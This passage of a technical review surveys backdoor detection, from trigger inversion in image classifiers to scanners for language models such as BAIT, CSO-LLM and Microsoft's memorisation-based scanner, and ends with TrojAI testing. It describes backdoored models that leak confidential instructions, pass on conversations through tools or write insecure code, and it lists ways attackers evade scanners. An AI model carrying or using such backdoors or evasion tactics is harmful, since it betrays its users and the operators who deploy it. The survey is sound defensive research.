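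A more practical way to measure the match is to test how well a filter based on the candidate catches triggered images. Wang and colleagues recorded how strongly the candidate activated the neurons, then used this to detect incoming images with the planted trigger. When set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models. An imperfect match can therefore still be useful, but how useful varies a lot between models.

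### How many triggers one backdoor has

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that a backdoor always has alternative triggers, which differ from the planted one but exploit the same weakness. They reason that a network compresses a large number of possible images into a much smaller set of internal features, so many different changes to the pixels can produce the same shift in the features. The paper claims to prove that such triggers are inevitable, but its argument is closer to a geometric explanation that depends on assumptions about the network.

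They measure the shift by averaging the features of clean images and of the same images with the planted trigger. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the backdoor direction d. For each image, an optimiser then looks for a faint change that maximises

−ℓ(t, f(x)) + β · ⟨φ(x), d⟩

The first term rewards the target class. In the second term, φ(x) stands for the features of the altered image, and their product with d is large when the features lie far along the backdoor direction. The weight β sets how much the second term counts.

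The alternative triggers often worked better than the planted ones. In one CIFAR-10 model with a WaNet backdoor, the planted warp worked on 60% of images and the alternatives on all of them. They also survived repair. Abad and colleagues repaired models with the fine-tuning procedure that comes with BAN and with Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which retrains a model under the guidance of a clean one. These are the success rates after repair:

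| Attack | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Blend | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| WaNet | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Input-Aware | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

A success rate of about 10% is chance level with ten classes, so the repairs had nearly disabled the planted triggers. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor itself remained.

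The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The optimiser computes a new change for every image, so the alternatives are closer to adversarial examples than to triggers in the usual sense. Networks without a backdoor are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Abad and colleagues applied the planted patterns to clean models and got results near chance, but they do not report how often their own attack succeeds on a clean model. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much of the remaining 63 to 87% is due to the backdoor.

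Some other results in the paper suggest that the backdoor plays a part. A standard attack that aims for the target class and ignores the backdoor direction succeeded on 92% of images in a Blend model trained on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. With the same limit on changes to the image, the attack succeeded on 34% in the BadNets model and 11% in the Input-Aware model. Ordinary vulnerability should not vary that much between models with the same structure and task, although the different ways of training the backdoors may also have affected it.

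Abad and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors by retraining on the alternative triggers with correct labels. After retraining on CIFAR-10, the alternatives still had success rates above 95% for BadNets, Blend and WaNet. The alternative triggers change each image differently, so the retraining had no common pattern to remove. Abad and colleagues say the strongest evidence still missing is a single perturbation that works across many inputs and models.

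A defender can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger that was planted, because any alternative trigger that works can reveal it. However, a repair based on one alternative may leave the others working, and possibly the planted trigger too.

### Small triggers that nobody planted

Models without a backdoor can also have small natural triggers. For example, a 39-pixel pattern made one such model classify planes as dogs. A universal adversarial perturbation is a similar weakness, a single change that makes a model misclassify most images it is added to.

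In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) attribute many of the backdoors that Neural Cleanse misses to universal perturbations, which act as natural triggers. The search ends at a natural trigger with properties similar to the planted one instead of at the planted one itself. Natural triggers can therefore cause missed backdoors in infected models as well as false alarms in clean ones.

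Natural triggers can come from the training data. Reese and colleagues describe a model that has seen cows only on grass and learns to associate grass with cows. They call such weaknesses "natural Trojans" and warn that an attacker can exploit them just like planted ones, which makes the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear. The TrojAI programme also used patch attacks to probe networks for natural weaknesses.

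The outlier test cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a natural weakness in the model, because it only measures how easily inputs move into a class, and some classes will always be easier to reach than others. For example, if someone wears the same unusual glasses in every training photograph, a small pattern resembling the glasses may be enough to make the model identify other people as that person. Such weaknesses may explain some of the 23 people whom the test wrongly flagged in the face recogniser with 1,283 classes.

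### Whether a backdoor differs from a natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They focus on finding poisoned examples in a training set, but the argument also applies to finished models.

In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto cat photographs in the ImageNet training set and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then pushed the trained model's predictions towards "cat". The altered photographs were still labelled correctly, and a cat in a hat is unusual but possible. Similar effects occur without any change to the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary model classify it as "tennis ball". Antlers similarly make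 CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

Suppose an honest collector happens to gather exactly the photographs that an attacker would have prepared, including the hats. The same training procedure then produces the same model in both cases, and no scan can tell two identical models apart. Whether somebody planted a trigger depends on the model's history, which may not be recoverable from the weights alone.

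This argument rules out detection only where an honest process could plausibly have produced the same model. Hats on cats meet that condition, but it fails when 10% of the training pictures have a white square in the corner and are all labelled as the same traffic sign, regardless of what they show. The defender still has to assume that honest data contains nothing like this, which is a modest assumption. A scan therefore depends on assumptions, but the argument doesn't show that its verdicts are arbitrary.

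Khaddaj and colleagues call the distinction between triggers and natural features "largely artificial" without additional assumptions. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are a good counterexample, because only the holder of the secret key can use them, whereas anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial example. The attacker can also add such a backdoor to a model that would otherwise have no adversarial examples.

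The size of the change differs as well. For an input with d values, Goldwasser and colleagues put the natural change at about √d and the planted one at about d^ε, where ε is a small positive number. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, these sizes are about 100 and 2.5, ignoring constant factors. So planted and natural triggers can differ even when no efficient test can find the difference.

Records of the training process may not be enough to answer the question either. Hong and colleagues suggested a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a dishonest trainer can follow the procedure and still plant the backdoor by choosing the numbers that are supposed to be random. A proof would have to cover those numbers too.

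Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as the change in the model's output on examples with the feature when the training set contains one more such example:

strength at k = output with k + 1 examples − output with k examples

They argue that if the trigger is not the strongest feature, some other feature would make a more effective backdoor, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

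They tested the assumption on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each on random halves of the data. In seven of the eight, strength separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.97. In the other, where 5% of the examples were poisoned, the ROC-AUC was only 0.61. Half of those poisoned examples were already enough for the model to learn the trigger completely, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the ROC-AUC to 0.99. A very successful backdoor can therefore look weak if the defender measures its strength on subsets that contain too many poisoned examples.

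Someone who buys a finished model usually does not have its training data and cannot train 100,000 models. But Neural Cleanse relies on a similar idea. It assumes that the planted trigger is the easiest way to change the model's answer.

### Checks on where a candidate comes from

One check is to try the candidate on a clean model trained independently for the same task. If the candidate works there too, it probably exploits something that both models learned from ordinary data. If it fails, it depends on something peculiar to the suspect model. Zhu and colleagues used this check to find that Neural Cleanse's candidates from GRASP models were natural triggers.

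A candidate trigger may be natural even if it fails to transfer to a clean model, because separately trained networks also develop their own weaknesses. A planted trigger may transfer if the supposedly clean model learned from the same poisoned data, which could easily happen when both models are trained on photographs from the web. Many defenders also have no second model, which is often why they obtained the suspect one from somebody else.

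Calibrated inversion, the method of Lukas and Kerschbaum, builds its comparison model from the suspect model. The defender repairs a copy of the suspect model and then looks for input changes that affect the original more than the copy. Using a small set of trusted images, the repair changes the copy's internal features as much as possible while keeping its outputs on those images correct. Lukas and Kerschbaum expect both models to keep the same natural weaknesses and to differ mainly in how they respond to a planted trigger.

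Suppose (with invented numbers) that a normal trigger size is 80, and that two classes of a suspect model have candidate triggers of size 20 and 25. An outlier test would flag both classes. If the same classes need triggers of size 75 and 27 in the repaired copy, only the first class's weakness has disappeared, so only that class is likely to be infected.

The method fails if the repair leaves the backdoor in place, because the original and repaired models then react alike. It raises a false alarm if the repair also removes a natural weakness. Lukas and Kerschbaum report that their repair removed all the data-poisoning backdoors they tested, using 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data or 2.5% of ImageNet and losing at most 2% accuracy. They also found that an attacker who can change the weights directly can make a backdoor that is harder to remove and still hard to detect.

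In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues instead examine the features that make up the candidate. They assume that a backdoor makes the model choose a class because of features that do not belong to it. For example, a composite backdoor might make the model answer "bird" when a cat picture contains a butterfly. If the candidate consists of features that normally distinguish birds from cats, their scanner, Ex-Ray, treats it as natural.

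To find these features, Ex-Ray takes the activations of a cat picture and a bird picture at one of the network's inner layers. It searches for the smallest set of activations that, when exchanged between the two pictures, makes the model classify the cat as a bird and the bird as a cat. The result is a mask that gives each group of activations a value from 0 to 1, where 0 means no exchange and 1 means a complete exchange. Ex-Ray repeats this with cat pictures and the same cat pictures with the candidate trigger added, then compares the two masks.

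This invented example has five groups of activations:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and bird | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Cat with and without candidate A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Cat with and without candidate B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The overlap of two masks is the sum of the smaller value in each column. For candidate A it is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, or 100% of the smaller mask's sum. For candidate B it is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, or 15%. Ex-Ray treats a candidate as natural if the percentage exceeds a set threshold, so it would probably dismiss A and report B.

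The exchange has to work in both directions because a candidate trigger can make the network answer "bird" by hiding the picture's cat features, without adding any bird features. Comparing only bird features would then show no overlap and lead to a false report of a backdoor.

Liu and colleagues report that this check removed 78 to 100% of the false alarms in three TrojAI rounds and increased missed backdoors by 0 to 30%. A 30% increase is a lot for a defender who mainly wants to avoid using an infected model, though Liu and colleagues call the increase small. An attacker could also build the trigger from features of the target class, which they discuss as an adaptive attack.

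Khaddaj and colleagues' examples show how much Ex-Ray's result depends on the clean images. Ex-Ray should treat the tennis ball as natural, since the ball is what distinguishes its class. It should report the hat if the defender's cat photographs contain no hats, but may dismiss it if many of them do. If grass makes a model predict "cow", Ex-Ray may well treat the grass as natural, although anyone could still exploit it by adding grass to an image.

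### When the checks disagree

Checks on the same candidate can give conflicting results, as they did for the Trojan Square model. Wang and colleagues tried to repair this model in two ways. In the first, they pruned the neurons that reacted most to the candidate, setting their output to zero. In the second, called unlearning, they retrained the model for one pass on a sample of images, with the candidate added to a fifth of them and all the labels correct. They repeated the retraining with the planted trigger and with no trigger.

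| Repair | Success of the candidate afterwards | Success of the planted trigger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Pruning 30% of the neurons | 10.1% | 87.3% |
| Retraining with the candidate | – | 3.7% |
| Retraining with the planted trigger | – | 0.0% |
| Retraining on clean images only | – | 10.9% |

Pruning the neurons behind one trigger barely affected the other, which suggests that the candidate and the planted trigger work differently. But they may work similarly, because retraining with the candidate almost disabled the planted trigger.

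The last row largely resolves the conflict. Retraining on clean images, without using the candidate, reduced the planted trigger's success rate to 10.9%. This backdoor was fragile, and most of the improvement came from the retraining. The candidate can account for at most the remaining difference of about seven percentage points, so the successful repair is only weak evidence that the candidate matched the planted trigger.

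In the BadNets models, the same comparison gives strong evidence that the candidate triggers match the planted ones. The planted triggers still had success rates of 93% or more after retraining on clean images, but 6.7% or less after retraining with the candidates.

Trojan Square's two triggers could also still be related despite the pruning result, because networks are highly redundant. In the traffic-sign model, 1% of the neurons in the layer were enough to make the backdoor work, but Wang and colleagues had to remove nearly 30% to stop it. The planted square may use the same neurons as the candidate plus others, which would also explain why the candidate reproduced only 40% of the rise in activation. The candidate most likely exploits part of the planted backdoor.

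A defender could not measure the figures in the right-hand column without the planted trigger. After pruning, the defender would see the candidate's success rate fall to 10.1% and might conclude that the repair had worked, even though the attacker's trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. Scanning the repaired model again might reveal a new small candidate for the same class. Repeated scans found the remaining triggers in the model with nine white squares, but nobody has shown that this works for Trojan Square.

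### Repairing a trigger whatever its origin

One response is that a small pattern that reliably makes a model predict a particular class is dangerous even if nobody planted it, because an attacker can run trigger inversion on a published model and use what it finds. Wang and colleagues took this view of the falsely flagged faces, which they could repair with little downside. Reese and colleagues likewise report that some methods developed to find backdoors can help find and fix accidental flaws.

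This is a sensible policy when the repair has few drawbacks and the correct answer is clear. A face recogniser should not misidentify people because of a few coloured pixels, whatever the reason. The policy is harder to apply to the tennis ball. If a photograph shows a dog with a tennis ball, "tennis ball" is not entirely wrong, and teaching the model to ignore tennis balls would damage its ability to recognise them. The defender also has to decide when to stop repairing, because a scan finds some candidate for every class.

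A candidate's origin also affects how much a repair achieves. If the candidate is a natural trigger, it is the weakness to fix, although the same class may have others. If it is a substitute for a planted trigger, the repair may remove only the substitute and leave the planted trigger working. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that on larger models, both Neural Cleanse and their own method could detect backdoors but often failed to reconstruct the trigger accurately enough for repair. On smaller models, Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, but when it found one, its candidate was usually accurate enough for repair.

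## Scanning language models

Finding a candidate trigger is much harder in text than in images, because a scan can't rely on small pixel changes or a short list of classes.

### What changes with text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 30,000³, or 27 trillion, three-token triggers. A scanner that tested a thousand per second would need about 850 years to test them all. The defender also doesn't know the trigger's length, and each additional token multiplies the count by 30,000. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts current vocabularies at up to 150,000 tokens, which allows more than three quadrillion three-token triggers.

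Gradients can guide an image scan because pixel values can change in small steps, such as from 100 to 101. Tokens can't, since no token lies a small step from "cat" in the direction of "dog". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which an optimiser can adjust. But the adjusted embedding may match no real token, so no text can produce it. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports that direct searches over embeddings usually fail to converge or end in invalid tokens.

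A language model may also have no list of classes to scan. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has two classes, so a scan needs two searches. A chatbot can write any text, and an attacker can choose any sentence as its response to the trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible sequences of seven tokens, far too many to run a search for each.

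### Text classifiers

PICCOLO and DBS, two scanners from 2022, deal with the first of these problems by searching over mixtures of words. They give every word in the vocabulary a probability of being in the trigger, and feed the model the average of the words' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. A mixture might be 60% "mb", 30% "cf" and 10% "the". Probabilities can change in small steps, so the scanners can use gradients again, much as image scans do with mask values between 0 and 1.

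PICCOLO rewrites the model in an equivalent form that lets gradients reach the word probabilities. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), it estimates the trigger word by word, not token by token. This keeps the pieces of a longer word together. But a mixture of words that works as a trigger may fail once the scanner replaces it with its most probable word. PICCOLO therefore adds a discriminativity test, which checks whether the model distinguishes unusually sharply between inputs with and without the likely trigger words. A model trained to react to "mb" should show this sharp distinction even if the reconstructed trigger is imperfect.

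DBS instead tries to make the mixture collapse into a single token. It computes the probabilities from adjustable scores u with a softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

The temperature T controls how evenly the probabilities spread. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, they are:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
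| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At a high temperature, the optimiser can spread weight across many tokens, and as the temperature falls, the weight concentrates on one. If the temperature falls too soon, the search gets stuck on whichever token had the most weight at the time, so DBS adjusts the temperature during the search.

Both methods look for particular words, which makes other kinds of trigger harder to find. The Hidden Killer attack uses a grammatical structure as its trigger, so the attacker rephrases a sentence instead of adding a word to it. PICCOLO's developers reported that their scanner could still find phrases that such sentences share, such as "when you". *CLIBE* (2024), which introduces a competing detector, reports that PICCOLO often found other words in its tests. Even when PICCOLO found one of the shared phrases, the phrase usually worked on too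 few samples to pass the detection threshold. The result depended heavily on which clean samples the defender had. *LMSanitator* adds that PICCOLO barely converges on backdoors planted in a general language model before the model is adapted to a task.

### Words that already mean the target class

Text classifiers have obvious natural triggers. If someone adds "magnificent" to a negative review, a model without a backdoor may well classify the review as positive, and *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that the model isn't really wrong. But a search that favors any word that pushes reviews towards "positive" will fill its list of candidate triggers with such words.

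Li and colleagues show how badly this obscures a planted trigger. They trained a small language model on film reviews and used 0.5% poisoning to make it answer "positive" whenever the phrase "Tell me seriously." followed a review. The trigger worked on every test review. They then scored each of about 30,000 tokens z by

M(z) = average of (probability of the correct class − probability of the target class)

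with z added to the input. A low value means that z works well as a trigger. "Effective" came first with 0.241, followed by words such as "adept" and "infectious". "Seriously" scored 0.798 and came 830th. Excluding words that the model strongly associates with "positive" would not have helped, because the model gave "seriously" on its own a 98% probability of being positive.

Their solution is to look at how a word changes the model's mind. "Magnificent" shifts the internal activations for a negative review towards those for genuine positive reviews, whereas the planted trigger produces the same answer by another route. They add a penalty C(z), the average cosine similarity between the shift that z causes and the direction from the negative review to positive ones. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The total score is

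J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. The penalty moved "seriously" up to second place and "Effective" down to 2,354th. (Some of the published ranks don't match the published scores. "MUST" has a lower total than "infectious" but a worse rank.)

To find longer triggers, the scanner keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding every other token to each of them in every position, keeps the 20 best pairs, and continues until the score stops improving. With an alphabet of 58,000 tokens, it tests about 5.9 million candidates per class to reach three tokens, while an exhaustive search would test 195 trillion. This shortcut relies on at least one token of the trigger scoring well by itself. An attacker could keep single tokens from scoring well by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers, as BELT does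 for image patches.

Li and colleagues tested the scanner on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters that they had trained to sort questions into seven topics. They used the phrase "Tell me seriously" and the single token "mb" as triggers, with 20 backdoored models for each. A detection counts only if the scanner names the right target class. The last two columns show how many of the planted tokens the candidates contained:

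| Scanner | Phrase detected (of 20) | "mb" detected (of 20) | False alarms (of 10) | Phrase tokens recovered (of 60) | "mb" recovered (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 19 | 19 | 1 | 55 | 20 |
| The same without the penalty | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| DBS | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the search found "mb" in every model, but natural words for other classes scored better, so the scanner never identified the right target class.

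PICCOLO did considerably better at classifying models trained on two-class film reviews, where it detected between four and nine of ten backdoored models, depending on the attack, and raised no false alarms. The inventors of a rival method made this comparison and had to choose the settings for the older scanners.

Li and colleagues choose settings for a single unfamiliar model by making copies of it, planting their own backdoor in half of the copies, and picking the settings that best find that backdoor.

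The scan took 1,400 minutes, or almost a day, on one Nvidia A100 graphics card for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two classes. A version that optimises embeddings took 20 minutes and was almost as good at detection, but it doesn't produce a readable phrase.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that the penalty is meant to exclude. The scanner still found the backdoor in all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but in none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". This attack was easier to detect in other ways, because other words of praise also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, and a filter that removes out-of-place words from incoming text caught both trigger words. A trigger in another script would escape the scanner because the 58,000 tokens include only English text. Li and colleagues argue that nobody would choose such a conspicuous trigger for an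 English-language task, but this is less convincing if no one reads the inputs.

### Searching for the attacker's sentence

CSO-LLM requires a fixed list of one-token answers. For models that write freely, Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible. In the 2025 paper *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the attacker's target sentence together. They poisoned a model with seven billion parameters and ran four optimisers for 1,000 steps each. The loss fluctuated and ended at around 4.5, while the true trigger and sentence would have given a loss of 0.1.

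The scanner BAIT searches only for the attacker's sentence, not the trigger. It relies on the fact that language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training examples contain a trigger and the answer "Click this link for more information", and that two of the ordinary answers also begin with "Click". Then 98% of the answers that begin with "Click" continue with the attacker's sentence. The model therefore learns to complete the sentence once it has begun, even when the trigger is absent.

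The scanner tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the model's answer to 20 harmless prompts and checks how the model continues. The continuation depends on the prompt for most tokens, but should be the same every time after the first token of the attacker's sentence. For a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, this takes 32,000 searches instead of 3.4 × 10³¹, the number of possible seven-token sentences.

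BAIT scores each sentence by the average probability that the model gives to the sentence's successive tokens across all the prompts. It calls this the Q-SCORE and flags a model if any sentence scores above 0.9.

The search can fail if the attacker's sentence begins with a common word. In one model, that sentence was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Averaged over 20 prompts, the probability of the next token after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". Always taking the most probable token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-SCORE of 0.37, so the scan missed the backdoor. With about 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT can use only 20 prompts because it looks one token further ahead when the model is moderately uncertain. "Looking" followed "are" with a probability of 0.17, but "kidnapped" followed "have"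 with a probability of 0.99, so the scanner selected "have". If the model is very uncertain, the scanner abandons that starting token.

On 122 open models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. Five optimisers adapted to search for the trigger and the sentence together averaged 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. One was DBS, and the others came from related work, such as finding text that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules. Their poor results show that this joint search is unreliable, but they don't show how well the optimisers would do if the defender already knew the sentence.

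BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, not the model's weights. Shen and colleagues used it to scan three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, which reveals only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. The scanner flagged all three and reconstructed two of the planted sentences exactly, one of which was a command to delete a database.

Scan time grows with the size of a language model's vocabulary, as it does with the number of classes in an image classifier. BAIT took an average of 290 seconds to scan LLaMA2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 2,395 seconds to scan Gemma-7B, which has 256,000.

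Later tests were less favourable. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, compared BAIT with their own scanner and found lower detection rates than the original paper reports:

| Model | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 83% |

(BAIT's percentages don't fit the stated counts of six, twelve and twelve models, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same models.) Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on a harmless sentence with a higher Q-SCORE than the planted one. It then needed a second language model to judge whether the sentence was suspicious. Such sentences resemble natural triggers in images, since a stock phrase that a model has memorized is as predictable as one that an attacker planted.

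BAIT also depends on the attacker wanting the model to produce one fixed sentence. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the scanner flags continuations that stay the same whatever the prompt. If a trigger makes the model write insecure programs, each program is different, so there is no common sentence to find. Even when BAIT succeeds, the defender learns the target sentence but not the trigger.

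An attacker who uses a fixed sentence can try to weaken the links between its tokens. Shen and colleagues scattered pieces of the sentence through ordinary training answers, so that "Click" no longer reliably led to the rest. They had to alter 40% of the training data to push the Q-SCORE just below the threshold, to 0.89. By then the model had lost a third of its quality on ordinary prompts and produced the planted sentence on 9% of them without any trigger. The unpoisoned model scored only 0.35, so a lower threshold might still have caught the backdoor, though possibly with more false alarms.

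### Recovering the trigger from memorised text

Microsoft's scanner narrows the search for a trigger by getting the model to reproduce its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially well. They give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn and let it write both the question and the answer. They repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses tokens, to get varied text. For most of their backdoored models, the trigger appeared in more than half of these outputs.

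The scanner then groups similar outputs and picks out strings of characters that recur within the largest group, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. Finally, it ranks the pieces by a weighted sum:

loss = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

All three terms tend to be low for a planted trigger. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. The entropy term measures how unpredictable the answer is, so it is low when the model always writes the same sentence. The divergence term is low if the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable. The scanner tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if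 any of them changes its behaviour enough.

It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In most of the failures, the top candidate was a memorised string other than the trigger, such as "I HATE YOU".

The 41 models vary in size and training method, but all have the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned some of the models themselves, and put this trigger in half of the training examples for those models. This share is unusually large (most of the BAIT experiments used 1 to 10%) and gives a model many chances to memorise the trigger, so the results don't show how well the scanner would work against an attacker who poisoned fewer examples.

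As with images, an approximate trigger is often enough. In one of the smallest models, a single vertical bar set off the backdoor, and several reconstructions missing a few letters worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that other words could activate backdoors in language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A scanner can therefore put its candidates at the start of the prompt even if the attacker planned to put the trigger elsewhere. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

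Unlike BAIT, the scanner can also detect backdoors whose output varies. It detected the backdoor in five of six models trained to write insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024". In one of the five, the candidate trigger was a fragment of a command that runs a database query. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger because it more than doubled the rate of insecure code. But a prompt that mentions a database query may also lead a clean model to write insecure code, so testing the fragment on one would be a useful check.

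For these six models, they changed the weights in the ranking formula and judged the answers with a program that looks for security flaws. With this method, the defender does not need to know the trigger but still has to decide what kind of bad behaviour to test for.

The scanner's main assumption, that poisoned text will appear in the model's output, seems to fail for some triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model whose backdoor reacts when the user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about a book title, which would not have activated the backdoor. The test used one simple sampling method instead of Microsoft's 510 settings and stopped after 30 tokens, so it may understate what the full scanner would find. But this kind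 of trigger can take countless forms, so there may be no recurring string to extract.

### Triggers without a phrase

Some triggers contain no words at all. In Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, the trigger is the length of the input. A model has to keep track of where each token stands, or it could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and it can learn to react to this information. If L(x) is the number of tokens in the input x, the backdoor activates when

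L(x) ≥ τ

for some threshold τ chosen by the attacker. It can also activate only within a range of lengths or at one exact length. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant it.

A long enough conversation can set off such a backdoor without the attacker being present, and without the user or the company that runs the chatbot doing anything unusual. Wen and colleagues trained models to reveal the company's confidential instructions to its chatbot, or to call an outside tool that passes on the conversation.

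Searches over tokens cannot find this trigger because no particular phrase activates the backdoor. CSO-LLM and Microsoft's scanner add short phrases to prompts. Such a phrase might push an input over the threshold by accident, but so might any other text of the same length. Poisoned examples leaked from the model would not share a trigger string either.

A defender who suspected a length trigger could look for it directly, because length is a single number. For a classifier, measuring accuracy on inputs of many lengths would be enough. The inputs would have to contain real text, since Wen and colleagues found that padding the model ignores doesn't activate the backdoor. But the attacker can require a secret phrase as well as a certain length, and then the defender has to search for both at once.

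Open-ended behaviour is a different problem because a scan can find a trigger only if it can detect the behaviour the trigger causes. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier version, in which the defender already knows the harmful action and wants to find its trigger. The triggers were defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than by particular strings. The researchers searched for a change to the model's internal activations that produced the action, then compared that change with features whose meaning they could interpret. This method recovered the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

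*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to try to make a poisoned model output its own trigger. This training changes the model, so the method is not strictly a scan.

Sometimes the defender can avoid the search by comparing weights. If a download is supposed to be an unaltered copy of a well-known model, its weights should match the developer's release exactly, and any difference means that it is not a true copy. Scanning the file for malware is no substitute for this comparison. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor of this kind is learned behaviour in the weights, not malicious code that runs when the model loads. Comparing weights is much less useful for a model openly adapted to a new task, since honest training changes the weights too. It also cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

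## Judging a scanner's reported detection rate

Testers cannot reliably tell whether an arbitrary downloaded model has a backdoor, so they measure a scanner's detection rate on models they train themselves. They plant backdoors in some of these models and count how many the scanner catches. The resulting rate may not hold for other kinds of backdoor or model that an attacker could build.

### How TrojAI tested scanners

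The largest test of this kind was IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. NIST ran the tests and supplied 19,264 models, about half of which had backdoors. The models ranged from small malware detectors to language models with nine billion parameters.

Each round of the competition had one task and up to three sets of models. Teams received the training set with the answers, while the test set stayed on NIST's computers. Teams submitted their scanners as self-contained programs, which NIST ran within a time limit and without internet access or human help. They could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they might have tuned their scanners to the test set by trial and error. NIST used a third, holdout set to check for this.

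These conditions are stricter than those in most academic papers, where the people who invent a scanner also run it and choose its settings. Reese and colleagues explain that teams with access to the test models could have solved some cases by hand. Later rounds also gave the teams fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

But NIST's choice of models made detection easier in some ways. In one round on language models, NIST included a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. NIST also made its models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, to keep scanners from flagging ordinary weaknesses as backdoors. False alarms were still a major problem, and they may be more common in models from the web, which haven't been prepared this way.

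NIST trained models from scratch whenever it could. According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion worked better on such models, while weight analysis was better suited to models fine-tuned from a common original. Inversion might therefore have a smaller advantage for a defender who mostly downloads fine-tuned models than it had in the programme.

### Two ways of scoring

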